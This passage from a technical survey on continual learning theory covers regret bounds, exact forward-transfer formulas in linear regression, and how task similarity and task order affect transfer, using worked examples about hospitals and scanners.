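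They then let the comparator move. Choose any sequence of reference points, and let P be the total distance it travels and V_ref the root-mean-square distance from each solution to its reference point. Up to constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes as T grows, the average regret is at most

[ V_ref + √( (1 + P)/T ) ] · √m.

Suppose the first 50 solutions lie within 0.1 of one point and the next 50 lie within 0.1 of a second point 1 unit away. Any fixed starting point has a V of about 0.5. A comparator that jumps once has V_ref = 0.1 and P = 1, so the bracket is about 0.24. But if the centre moves by 0.01 at every hospital, P grows in proportion to T and the second term never falls below 0.1.

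Regret against a moving comparator is called dynamic regret. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that in the worst case it must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, so the bounds depend on a quantity such as P. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) applies the approach to policies for restoring electricity after an outage, and its bound on the average gap to the best policy contains √(T(1 + P)). As printed, this term grows with the number of tasks, but it should presumably be divided by T because the bound is on an average.

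In *Meta-LinEXP3*, Li, Xu and Xie (2026) study tasks in which an adversary picks the losses and the learner sees only the loss of its chosen action. Before each task, the learner builds a prior over actions from the completed tasks. If the prior's error on the coming task shrinks towards zero, the average regret per task does too. They verified the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, but they assume that the error shrinks and do not prove that it does for the priors in their experiments. They also state that total regret can grow in proportion to T when the tasks are unrelated. In simulations with 20 tasks, the prior reduced regret by 5% when the tasks were least alike and by 22% when they were fully aligned.

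How much old data a learner should use also depends on how the solutions move. For quadratic losses, Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that training on the whole past is best in the long run if the distance between solutions stays bounded, and training on the current task alone is best if the solutions drift steadily in one direction. If the solutions follow a random walk, a limited window of recent tasks is best. In one simulation, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one training step, but only two tasks when each lasted 100 steps.

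### From low regret to the next task

Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a bound on transfer risk. After T tasks, the learner picks one of them at random, say task t, and goes back to the representation g_t that it used there. It runs the within-task algorithm on the new task's sample and picks one of the m successive predictors at random. Alquier and colleagues prove that the expected risk of this predictor is at most

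min over g of E_task[ lowest risk of any layer on g ] + β(m) + √( ln M / 2T ).

The crucial step replaces the new task with task t. The learner chose g_t using only tasks 1 to t − 1, so if all tasks are independent draws from one environment, g_t has the same expected loss on the new task as on task t, and the regret bound already covers the loss on task t. This step brings back the assumption that tasks are sampled independently. Without it, another assumption has to link past tasks to the next one, such as Pentina and Lampert's condition that a transfer algorithm's expected risk stays constant.

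In their first paper, Khodak and colleagues give a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, with an added term of √(8 ln(1/δ) / T), which is 0.49 for 100 tasks and δ = 0.05. In their second, the corresponding term is of order 1/√(mT). This is consistent with the earlier finding that a term of order 1/√T can be unavoidable, because that finding concerns a frozen representation, and no layer can repair a bad one. Gradient descent can move away from a bad starting point, so the damage per example is at most of order 1/√m.

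The earlier example with two makes of scanner shows what can go wrong without the exchange. Map A suits only the first make and map B only the second. Suppose every hospital has so many scans that only the choice of map matters. The first 100 hospitals own the first make and the 101st owns the second. Over the first 100, the reweighting learner has an average error of about 0.03, and by the end map B has less than 0.001% of the weight. At hospital 101, the learner gets half the scans wrong. Its compound regret is still about 0.03, because the best fixed map in hindsight is A, which fails there too. Guarantees for each individual task, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, rule this out, but they need stronger assumptions.

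Low regret can hide negative transfer. If the two makes alternate, the learner and each map all have an average error of 0.25, so the learner's regret is almost zero. But a scratch learner that tried both maps at each hospital would make almost no errors. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a related effect in simulations that combined five agents' predictions. When the agents' quality rose and fell repeatedly, a fixed weighting became competitive and the measured regret fell.

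Alquier and colleagues' algorithm can guard against this if the scratch learner is added to its list of candidates. By the same proof, the learner's expected average loss then exceeds the scratch learner's by at most √(ln(M + 1) / 2T), whatever the order of the tasks. With two maps and 100 hospitals, this bound is 0.074. It limits negative transfer on average but doesn't guarantee any positive transfer, and the learner can still do worse than the scratch learner at the next hospital.

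## Exact forward transfer in linear models trained task after task

An upper bound on a learner's loss or regret isn't enough to show that experience helped. Linear regression on Gaussian inputs avoids this problem because it is simple enough to give exact formulas for the expected error of both the continual learner and the learner trained from scratch. The difference between the two errors is the forward transfer. In this setting, ordinary sequential training helps only when the tasks are quite similar and does harm otherwise.

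### Fitting each task with the smallest change

*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) studies a sequence of T regression tasks. For example, each task could be to predict a severity score from d measurements of a scan at a different hospital. At hospital t, the score is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise with variance σ². The unknown weights form a vector w_t*, the task's "solution". At every hospital, the measurements are independent standard Gaussian variables. Each hospital supplies m scans, and m is smaller than d, so infinitely many weight vectors fit its scores perfectly.

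The learner starts with all weights at zero. At each hospital, it moves to the closest weight vector that fits that hospital's data perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at the same point. The learner stores only its current weights, so it belongs to the sequential setting.

With these inputs, the excess risk of a weight vector w on task t under squared loss equals the squared distance ‖w − w_t*‖². Below, "error" means this squared distance averaged over the random scans and noise, with the solutions held fixed. Let r = 1 − m/d be the share of the d dimensions that one hospital's scans give no information about. With 500 scans and 1,000 measurements, r is 0.5.

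For d ≥ m + 2, Lin and colleagues prove exact formulas for two quantities. One is the final model's error averaged over all T tasks:

(r^T/T) · Σ ‖w_i*‖² + ((1 − r)/T) · Σ_i r^(T−i) Σ_k ‖w_k* − w_i*‖² + (1 − r^T) · dσ²/(d − m − 1).

The first term is what remains of the error at the zero starting point, the second comes from differences between tasks, and the third comes from label noise. The other quantity is forgetting, averaged over tasks 1 to T − 1. Task i contributes

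(r^T − r^i)·‖w_i*‖² + Σ_{j>i} c_ij·‖w_i* − w_j*‖² + (r^i − r^T)·dσ²/(d − m − 1),

where c_ij = (1 − r)(r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j)). For two noise-free tasks whose solutions have length 1 and lie a squared distance D apart, forgetting is (1 − r)(D − r). With r = 0.5 it is negative when D is below 0.5, so training on the second hospital then improves predictions at the first.

Forward transfer isn't among these main quantities. Lin and colleagues define it later in the paper as the continual learner's error minus the scratch learner's. They interpret a positive value as a benefit, but it means the continual learner did worse. They examine only the continual learner's error, because the scratch learner's doesn't depend on earlier tasks. Their printed formula for the continual learner's error also lacks a factor of 1 − r^t in the noise term. Examining this error alone is enough to show that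 similar and recent tasks help more than others, but not whether earlier tasks help overall.

### Deriving the gain over a scratch learner

The sign of the effect in their model follows in a few steps, shown below, from their formula for how the error changes from one task to the next.

1. Before training on task t, the learner's weights differ from the solution by some vector. Part of that vector lies in the m-dimensional space that the new scans span, and the rest is perpendicular to it. Without noise, fitting the scans removes the first part and leaves the second alone. A random m-dimensional space contains, on average, a share m/d of any fixed vector's squared length, so a share r of the squared distance remains.

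2. Fitting noisy scores perfectly also puts noise into the weights, which adds mσ²/(d − m − 1) to the expected error. Therefore

E‖w_t − w_t*‖² = r·E‖w_(t−1) − w_t*‖² + mσ²/(d − m − 1).

3. The scratch learner follows the same rule but starts from zero, so its error is r·‖w_t*‖² + mσ²/(d − m − 1).

4. The noise terms cancel when we subtract, and the forward transfer is

r · ( ‖w_t*‖² − E‖w_(t−1) − w_t*‖² ).

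Transfer is therefore positive exactly when the old weights are closer to the new solution than zero is. The expression in brackets is the advantage before any training on the new task. This is Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 2017 measure in units of risk. In this model, training shrinks that advantage by the factor r but never changes its sign, unlike in the earlier example with learners A and B.

To get an explicit formula, suppose all solutions have length 1 and the new one lies at the same squared distance D from every earlier one. Applying step 2 to each earlier task in turn gives

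gain on task t = r · (1 − r^(t−1)) · ( 1 − D − dσ²/(d − m − 1) ).

This difference is exact, but it is measured against one particular scratch learner. Without noise, that learner is the best of those that respect rotation. As in the half-space result of Maurer and colleagues, such learners must choose a vector in the space spanned by their scans. The scratch learner chooses the smallest vector that fits perfectly, which is the point in that space closest to the solution. A positive gain therefore proves forward transfer over all learners that respect rotation in the sequential setting, though not over others such as the Lasso.

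### Why the tasks must lie within 60 degrees

The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ. So without noise, the last factor in the gain is 2cos θ − 1, which is positive only when θ is below 60 degrees. The table gives the gain for r = 0.5, where the scratch learner's error is 0.5.

| Angle between solutions | cos θ | Gain on task 2 | Gain on task 4 | Gain after many tasks |
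|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +0.25 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75.5° | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.25 | −0.44 | −0.50 |

More tasks enlarge the effect but don't change its sign. If the solutions are too far apart, a longer history makes the learner worse.

The threshold is 60 degrees rather than 90 because learned weights can add error as well as remove it. After one task, the weights have an average squared length of 1 − r, which adds 1 − r to the starting error on the next task. Their overlap with the new solution subtracts 2(1 − r)cos θ, so the two effects cancel when cos θ = 1/2. Unrelated tasks are well past 60 degrees because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. After a long history of such tasks, the error is twice that of a learner starting from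 scratch.

If the earlier solutions lie at different angles to the new one, the noise-free gain is the sum of (1 − r)·r^(t−i)·(2cos θ_i − 1) over the earlier tasks i. Each earlier task helps or hurts depending on its angle θ_i, and more recent tasks have more weight, so task order matters.

The size of the gain also depends on how much data each hospital has. On the second task, the gain is r(1 − r)(1 − D), which is largest in magnitude when m is half of d. It is small with very few scans because the model learns little from the first hospital, and small with nearly d scans because the second hospital's own data is almost sufficient. Lin and colleagues also treat the case where m exceeds d. The least-squares solution is then unique, so the starting point makes no difference and forward transfer is exactly zero.

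Label noise makes the condition stricter. With d = 1,000, m = 500 and σ² = 0.1, the noise term is 0.2, so the cosine must exceed 0.6 and the angle must be below about 53 degrees. At σ² = 0.499, the noise term reaches 1, and even a sequence of identical tasks brings no gain. The scratch learner is also useless at this noise level, since its error of 1 equals that of always predicting zero.

In *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, Karakida and Akaho (2021) found the same threshold for extremely wide neural networks. The weights of these networks barely move during training, so the networks behave like linear models with a very large number of fixed features. The two tasks in the study are noise-free and share an input distribution, and their target functions have similarity ρ. When the first task has far more data than the second, the error on the second is about 2(1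 − ρ) times the scratch learner's. Transfer is therefore positive only for ρ above 1/2. If all the features are equally strong, the full formula gives a ratio of r + 2(1 − r)(1 − ρ), which is exactly the ratio for the second task in the linear model.

### Starting from the mean of earlier solutions

The learner can avoid the 60-degree limit by training twice on each hospital's data. The first run starts from zero, and the learner adds the resulting solution to a running mean of the solutions from all such runs. The second run starts from the mean for the earlier hospitals, and the learner uses its result as the predictor. Between hospitals, the learner stores only the running mean and the number of hospitals seen.

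Suppose every pair of solutions is at the same angle θ. A scratch solution recovers, on average, a share 1 − r of the true one, and averaging cancels the parts that differ between hospitals. In the long run, the mean has a squared length of (1 − r)²·cos θ and an overlap of (1 − r)·cos θ with the new solution. Putting these into the formula for the gain gives

long-run gain = r · (1 − r²) · cos θ,

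which is positive at any angle below 90 degrees. Averaging also removes the label noise in the earlier solutions, so this limit holds with noise too. The next table shows the noise-free errors for cos θ = 0.25 and r = 0.5.

| Task | Scratch | Plain sequential | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
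| Long run | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The new learner beats the scratch learner from the fourth hospital onwards, while the plain sequential learner's error settles 50% above the scratch learner's. The new and plain learners see the same scans in the same order, and neither keeps any old data. Storing one vector is enough for the new learner to beat the scratch learner, so the plain learner's disadvantage comes from its algorithm rather than from missing information.

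With r = 0.5, the plain learner has a lower long-run error than the running mean once the cosine exceeds 0.8. The mean is too short because each scratch solution recovers only half of the true one. Multiplying the mean by d/m corrects its length and gives a long-run error of r(1 − cos θ), half the plain learner's 2r(1 − cos θ) at every angle. At a cosine of 0.25, the error falls to 0.375. But the multiplication also magnifies random variation, so in this example it reduces the error only after more than 21 earlier hospitals.

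Starting from a shared vector is an established idea in meta-learning, and Khodak and colleagues' regret bounds already used a running average of solutions. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (2019) compares a learner that penalises distance from zero with one that penalises distance from the best shared vector. Its bounds are better for the shared vector when each task has little data and the variance of the solutions is much smaller than their average squared length. In the example with unit-length solutions, this variance is 1 − cos θ. *Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* (2020) gives a sequential version, with a regret bound, that updates the shared vector either after each example or at the end of each task.

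Of the conditions for transfer that Meng and colleagues list, the angle describes only those that concern the source task. At 75.5 degrees, the plain learner and the running-mean learner have the same source tasks, but only the running-mean learner carries knowledge from them forward in a useful form.

The mean is still useless when the solutions cancel out, even if they share a representation. For example, they might all use the same ten measurements out of 1,000 but with random signs. A learner could then store a separate penalty for each measurement, low for the ten that matter and high for the rest. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, show that on a single noise-free task with a sparse solution and fewer samples than dimensions, equal penalties can give arbitrarily many times the error of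 well-chosen ones. Their result assumes the right penalties are known, but a continual learner would have to estimate them from earlier tasks.

### Can regularisation do the averaging?

A continual learner can also approach the mean solution without computing it separately. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, change the training rule so that the learner no longer fits each task perfectly. It minimises

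‖errors on the m scans‖² + λd·‖w − w_(t−1)‖²,

where a larger λ makes it change its weights less. As λ approaches zero, they recover the formula of Lin and colleagues for the average error. If the solutions are independent draws from one distribution, the best fixed λ grows roughly like T/ln T. With ever more tasks and then ever stronger regularisation, the weights converge to the mean solution.

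However, Karpel and colleagues choose λ to minimise the average error over all tasks seen so far, whereas forward transfer concerns only the current task. A learner with very strong regularisation hardly adapts to that task. At a cosine of 0.25, its error on a new task approaches 0.75, the distance from the mean to the new solution. This is as high as the plain sequential learner's error and worse than the scratch learner's 0.50. If the learner instead started from the regularised weights and fitted the new scans fully, its error would be 0.375. The same weights can therefore produce negative or positive transfer, depending on whether the learner then fully fits the new task.

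Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as regularisation and takes less computation. Karpel and Soudry prove that for independent solutions the best step size shrinks like (ln T)/T and gives an average error close to that of the best λ. A company could therefore tune the step size on ten hospitals and multiply it by 0.03 for a sequence of 1,000 hospitals. Small neural networks followed the same pattern in tests on handwritten digits, although the theory covers only linear models.

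The pattern fails when the solutions move in a cycle. Karpel and Soudry consider solutions of the form A + sin(2πft)·B, which swing back and forth around a centre A. They score the final model on tasks at the same point in the cycle as the latest one. In a numerical search, the best step size no longer shrank to zero as T grew, so the learner should keep following the swings. A running mean would settle on A, which is a disadvantage if the cycle is slow, because the previous hospital's solution is then nearly right for the next one.

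Zhao, Su and Yang (2025), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression*, make forward transfer one of their main quantities. For the same kind of regularised learner, they derive its exact limit as m and d grow in proportion, and allow the spread of the inputs to differ between tasks. But all their tasks have the same solution, so the angle between solutions is always zero. Their scratch learner uses the same regularisation strength as the continual learner, but its penalty pulls towards zero. A strong penalty keeps it close to zero however informative the new data are, which makes it a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would tune the penalty separately for each learner.

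### Similar features and similar readouts

Tasks may resemble each other in two ways that a single angle cannot distinguish. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) separates the features that a network extracts from its readout, the weights that turn those features into an answer. Classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large may need the same features but different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can share a readout.

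Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, gives an exact formula for a linear model with this structure. A few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs. Between two tasks, the map from hidden variables to inputs has correlation ρ_a, the feature similarity, and the map from hidden variables to outputs has correlation ρ_b, the readout similarity. After unlimited training on the first task, the learner's advantage over an untrained model on the second is

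ρ_a · (2ρ_b − ρ_a),

in units where the untrained model's error is 1. With identical features, this is 2ρ_b − 1, so the readout correlation must exceed 1/2, the same threshold as 60 degrees.

Feature similarity (ρ_a) and readout similarity (ρ_b) have very different effects. With ρ_a = 1 and ρ_b = 0.25, the advantage is −0.50, but swapping the two values makes it +0.44. The model responds strongly to familiar inputs, which does harm when the readout has changed, and weakly to unfamiliar ones, which limits the damage. For a given readout similarity, transfer is best when the feature similarity equals it, and increasing feature similarity beyond that point makes transfer worse.

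Weakening the response to old features can therefore help. Hiratani switches off a random share of the inputs for each task, which multiplies ρ_a by the share that remains active. With ρ_a = 1 and ρ_b = 0.25, keeping a quarter of the inputs active raises the advantage from −0.50 to +0.06. In Lin and colleagues' model, the learner can multiply its weights by cos θ before training on the second task. Its noise-free gain then becomes r(1 − r)cos²θ, which is never negative. Both methods require an estimate of how similar the tasks are.

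Hiratani measures performance before any training on the second task. Because Hiratani's model has unlimited data, both the experienced learner and one starting from scratch would end with zero error, and the gain after training would be zero. The formula describes an initial advantage, which matters for forward transfer in the sense used here only if data on the new task are limited. In a test on handwritten digits, changing the map from hidden variables to outputs made transfer negative, as the theory predicted.

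### What does not carry over to deep networks

In the linear model, enough data always remove the extra error caused by a bad starting point. A network that learns its own features can get stuck instead. Lee and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on one task and then on another, with a separate readout for each task and a fresh example at every step. Just after the switch to the second task, networks learned faster if the tasks had similar features. Later, all of them reached a plateau, and only those whose tasks had nearly unrelated features escaped it.

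This is almost the reverse of the 60-degree rule. Lee and colleagues define transfer as the fall in error on the second task since the switch, without comparing it to a learner trained from scratch. But they report that the same network would learn the second task easily from random weights, so the networks that stayed on the plateau showed negative transfer in the long run. In simulations with much wider networks, initial learning speed depended roughly on the sum of feature and readout similarity. Except when tasks were nearly identical, long-run transfer was slightly better when features differed and readouts were moderately similar.

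In the very wide networks that Karakida and Akaho study, where the weights barely change during training, separate readouts don't affect one another. Earlier tasks therefore neither help nor harm a new task with its own readout, and the 60-degree rule applies only when tasks share a readout.

In Lin and colleagues' model without noise, repeating a task always helps. Karakida and Akaho find that when some features are stronger than others, repeating a task can hurt if the sample sizes are unequal. Their formula shows one way this happens. Fitting a small first sample exactly adds spurious fine detail to the learned function. A large second sample is enough to teach the broad pattern to a learner starting from scratch, so a learner already trained on the first sample gains little from that training and keeps some of the spurious detail. Karakida and Akaho also prove that the error falls from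 task to task when the sample sizes are equal.

In deep networks, the running mean has its own problem, because averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a different function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes, so two networks trained from scratch may learn the same function with their units in a different order. Starting every scratch run from the same initial weights should help if the weights move little during training, because the network is then nearly linear in the weight changes.

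Lin and colleagues used their analysis to improve a method for deep networks. The original method reuses network weights from the two old tasks most closely related to the new one, and they gave the more recent of the two a factor of 1.2 and the older one 0.8. After training on the last task, average accuracy across all tasks rose from 74.5% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100 photographs and from 96.3% to 96.8% on digits with rearranged pixels. Because this average covers all tasks, it combines forward transfer with reduced forgetting.

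Negative transfer can also be much more severe than in the linear model, where perpendicular tasks at worst double the scratch learner's noise-free error. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024) analyse deep, wide networks. Like Lin and colleagues' learner, these networks fit each new task with a small change to their weights, but they have a separate readout for each task. Shan and colleagues find an abrupt transition that depends on how similar the tasks are and on the number of training examples relative to the network's width. When the tasks are dissimilar enough, the network remembers the old tasks perfectly and fits the new training data, but completely fails to generalise on the new task.

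## How the order of tasks changes transfer

In Lin and colleagues' linear model, recent tasks affect the next one more than older tasks do, so the same hospitals can help or harm each other depending on when they join. Most researchers who study task order look for the order that minimises forgetting or error at the end, but that order can be bad for learning new tasks.

### What theorems assume about order

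Order does not matter if tasks are independent draws from a fixed environment, as in Baxter's theory, because every order of the same tasks is equally likely and an offline learner pools the same data whatever the order. Regret bounds and Wang, Zhang and Vinayak's theorem instead allow an adversary to choose the order. These guarantees hold for every order but do not show which is better.

Other theorems fix the tasks and assume only that their order is random. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) cites such a result for regression tasks that a single weight vector can fit perfectly. After k tasks in random order, the expected training loss averaged over all tasks is at most 13/√k. An untrained model's loss is at most 1 on this scale, so the bound is informative only beyond 169 tasks.

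The learner may also choose the order itself. Pentina, Sharmanska and Lampert (2014), in *Curriculum Learning of Multiple Tasks*, study a learner that keeps a separate linear classifier for each task and trains each one starting from the previous one. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all orders of the T tasks at once,

½ · (average risk) ≤ average of [ soft training error + ‖w_i − w_(i−1)‖² / (2√m) ] + [ 1/8 + ln(1/δ)/T + ln T ] / √m.

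Here w_i is the i-th classifier the learner trains and w_0 is zero. The soft training error counts an example on the decision boundary as half an error. Because the bound holds for every order, the learner can choose the order with the lowest right-hand side after seeing the data.

One experiment used five tasks with 42 training images each. For δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound alone gives a risk of 0.72, so the bound is vacuous. Its first bracket can still be used to rank task orders, and it ranks an order higher when neighbouring tasks have similar classifiers. To pick each next task, the learner trains on every remaining one. This takes 15 training runs for five tasks and requires all the samples in advance.

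The risk in this theorem is measured on each task just after training on it, and is called the first-encounter error below. A learner trained from scratch on each task has the same error whatever the order, so the order with the lowest mean first-encounter error has the most forward transfer.

### Two A tasks and two B tasks

Suppose two hospitals have the solution A and two have the solution B, where A and B are perpendicular vectors of length 1. There is no label noise, and r = 0.5, as with 500 scans of 1,000 measurements each. In the linear model, training on a hospital's data halves the error on its own solution and changes the error on the other solution to half its old value plus 1. The weights start at zero, so both errors start at 1. This gives the following results.

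| Order | Error just after each task | Mean first-encounter error | Forgetting | Final average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.50, 0.25, 0.88, 0.44 | 0.516 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| ABBA | 0.50, 0.75, 0.38, 0.81 | 0.609 | 0.521 | 1.0 |
| ABAB | 0.50, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.641 | 0.479 | 1.0 |

The best order for retention, ABAB, is the worst for forward transfer. A learner trained from scratch has an error of 0.5 at every hospital, so the average gain across the last three hospitals is −0.02 for AABB and −0.19 for ABAB. Contrary to what Benavides-Prado and Riddle's corollary suggests, later tasks need not benefit more, since the third hospital in AABB has the highest error of the four.

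The reversal follows from the definitions. Let E be the mean first-encounter error and G the final average error. Adding up the rise in error on every task gives, for any learner,

forgetting = (T/(T − 1)) · (G − E).

In Lin and colleagues' formula, task order affects G only through each task's total squared distance from all the others. Here that total is 4 for every task, so G is 1.0 in every order. With G fixed, less forgetting must mean a higher first-encounter error.

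When G does vary, minimising forgetting can be an even worse guide. Lin and colleagues prove that, with one special task and T − 1 identical ones, forgetting is lowest when the special task comes somewhere between second place and place T/2. With six hospitals, one with solution A and five with solution B, and the same r, forgetting is lowest, at −0.022, when A comes second. Moving A to first place lowers the mean first-encounter error from 0.404 to 0.326 and the final average error from 0.385 to 0.365. Forgetting nevertheless rises to 0.047, only because the learner had learned the tasks better initially.

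### Why dissimilar neighbours can help at the end

Lin and colleagues prove that, for four or six tasks split equally into two groups, perfect alternation between the groups minimises forgetting. They expect the same for more groups, and prove it for six tasks in three groups. In tests with a small network on handwritten digits, using two pairs of tasks, one of the two alternating orders always had the least forgetting of the six possible orders.

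In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), Bell and Lawrence found that forgetting was lowest along the longest path through the tasks, the one that maximises the total distance between neighbours. They had expected that placing similar tasks next to each other would work best. The effect was smaller with ten tasks than with five, also contrary to their prediction.

Tsipory and colleagues give a geometric explanation for tasks that share one solution w*. Each task's data leave a set of weight vectors that fit perfectly, and all these sets contain w*. Training moves the weights to the nearest point in the next task's set, so by Pythagoras' theorem

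(new distance to w*)² = (old distance to w*)² − (distance moved)².

Large moves therefore bring the weights closer to w*. Suppose the sets are four lines through w* in a plane, at angles of 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees, and the learner is 1 unit from w* after training on the first. It ends 0.83 units from w* if it visits the lines in that order, but 0.36 units away if the order is 0, 60, 20, 40.

By the same equation, the squared moves over the whole sequence add up to the total fall in squared distance to w*, which is 0.31 for the first order and 0.87 for the second. If the inputs are suitably scaled, each squared move equals the learner's loss on a task before training on it. The second order therefore brings the learner closer to w*, but the learner makes larger errors at the start of tasks. Tsipory and colleagues recommend placing dissimilar tasks next to each other for a low final loss,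 and suggest that placing similar tasks together may be better when predictions during learning matter.

The greedy learner always moves to the remaining task whose set is farthest away. In simulations with 50 regression tasks and with 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, it converged faster than a learner with a random order. Using 1% of the data to estimate which task to pick worked about as well. But the worst case is bad. For any d of at least 30, the paper constructs d − 1 tasks on which a single greedy pass ends with a loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), whereas the loss under a random order would eventually vanish. Allowing the learner to repeat tasks restores convergence, as does switching to a random order once the moves become small.

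Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, add a second rule, which they call "periphery-to-core", that tasks should be learned in order from least to most typical. They derive both rules from an exact formula for the final error in a linear model like Hiratani's. The periphery-to-core rule works when tasks are fairly similar on average, but is unreliable when the average similarity is only slightly positive.

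Suppose five tasks, A to E, form a chain in which only neighbours are directly related. The final errors of the best and worst orders differ by a factor of about seven. With a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs of neighbouring tasks, the formula gives an average final error of 0.123 for ABCDE and 0.025 for AECDB, where the untrained error is 1. Data are unlimited, as in Hiratani's model, so the final error consists entirely of forgetting. The average error on tasks two to five, measured just before training on each, is 0.25 for ABCDE and 0.29 for AECDB. AECDB therefore gives a slightly worse start on new tasks, despite its lower final error.

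Li and Hiratani then tested the rules on the image collections Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each, they made 100 sets of five tasks by dividing ten labels into pairs, and compared the rules with the average over 30 random orders per set. They estimated the similarity of two tasks by training a network on one and testing it on the other without further training. Both rules gave higher final average accuracy than random orders and their own reversals. The periphery-to-core rule was slightly better on average than the rule about dissimilar neighbours.

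### Why one theory favours similar neighbours

*Formalizing Forgetting*, from October 2026, studies a learner that makes a single pass over each task's data by stochastic gradient descent. Its upper bound on forgetting contains the factor

q = 4(1 − γμ)^m,

where γ is the step size and μ measures how strongly curved the loss is. If q is below 1, the bound is lowest when similar tasks are far apart. If q is above 1, or if the loss is convex without a guaranteed minimum curvature, the task-distance terms in the bound favour keeping similar tasks close together.

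I would not read much into this switch, because the 4 comes from inequalities in the proof. With γμ = 0.001 and 1,000 samples, a pass shrinks the squared distance to the task's solution to 37% of its starting value, apart from noise, yet q is 1.47, so the bound behaves as if errors grew from task to task. The paper also bounds the first-encounter error, and this bound reverses the preference in both cases. It favours placing similar tasks close together if q is below 1 and far apart if q is above 1, so the two objectives conflict even within this theory.

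The experiments are stronger evidence for keeping similar tasks together. A network learned six tasks, two of them similar, with 2,000 samples per task. One of the similar tasks always came first, and the other came one, three or five places later. In the table, backward transfer is the negative of forgetting, and the last column follows from the identity above.

| Data | Places apart | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Mean first-encounter accuracy |
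|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with rearranged pixels | 1 | 75.4% | +5.9 | 70.5% |
| | 3 | 74.2% | +5.8 | 69.4% |
| | 5 | 73.6% | +5.3 | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 23.6% | +2.0 | 21.9% |
| | 3 | 23.2% | +1.8 | 21.7% |
| | 5 | 21.7% | −0.5 | 22.1% |

Keeping the similar tasks together improved final accuracy by about 1.8 points on both data sets. First-encounter accuracy rose by 1.3 points on the digits and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. In contrast, the exact formula of Lin and colleagues with r = 0.5, applied to a sequence of two identical tasks and four unrelated ones, gives the least forgetting when the identical tasks are farthest apart.

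The training regime probably explains much of this difference. In the linear model, the learner fits each task's data perfectly before moving on. The network received only about 16 updates per task, and in most of these runs its accuracy on old tasks was still rising as it trained on new ones. A second similar task straight after the first may mainly give the network extra training time.

The studies also mean different things by "similar", as the next table shows.

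| Work | Objective | Training on each task | Similar tasks have | Favoured neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Forgetting | Fits limited data exactly | Close solutions | Dissimilar |
| Li and Hiratani | Final average error | Unlimited data | Correlated inputs | Dissimilar |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Final training loss | Fits the data exactly | Solution sets at small angles | Dissimilar |
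| *Formalizing Forgetting* | Bound on forgetting | A single pass | Close solutions | Depends on q |
| Pentina and colleagues | Bound on first-encounter error | Stays near the previous classifier | Close learned classifiers | Similar |

Suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic rule, but their scans vary in different measurements. Tsipory and colleagues would call these tasks dissimilar, and placing them together helps because each provides information the other lacks. The tasks are identical by Lin and colleagues' measure because they have the same solution. Tasks that are dissimilar by that measure require conflicting weights, as A and B do above.

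Only Pentina and colleagues choose the task order to reduce the error on each task when the learner first encounters it. Their learner stores a classifier for every task, so it doesn't forget earlier ones. Their result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove forward transfer.

### The starting task

First-encounter error also depends on which task comes first, because no earlier task can help the model learn it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained models to predict the movements of road users in four kinds of road layout. They ran all 24 orders with four algorithms, three times each. Order accounted for 65–91% of the variation in first-encounter error and backward transfer, and the choice of starting task accounted for 90–99% of that effect. Starting with urban merges, the smallest task, was the problem, because the models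 couldn't learn it from scratch. The order of the remaining tasks mattered about as much as the randomness of training.

The linear model shows why sample size can matter so much. Suppose two hospitals have noise-free data, the same solution and 1,000 measurements per scan, but one has 800 scans and the other has 100. If the large hospital comes first, the error is 0.20 after training on the first hospital and 0.18 after the second. If the small one comes first, the errors are 0.90 and 0.18. The final error is the same in either order, but the mean first-encounter error rises from 0.19 to 0.54 when the small hospital comes first.

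Learning the first task badly also distorts comparisons of forgetting. Li and colleagues' measure averages backward transfer over all stages and gives the first task's initial error a weight of 11/18, so a model that starts badly can appear to improve greatly on that task later. On one measure of first-encounter error, the ranking of the four algorithms reversed completely between two task orders that differed only in their last two tasks. The researchers traced both rankings to random variation on the first task, which was the same in both orders.

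### When the learner does not control the order

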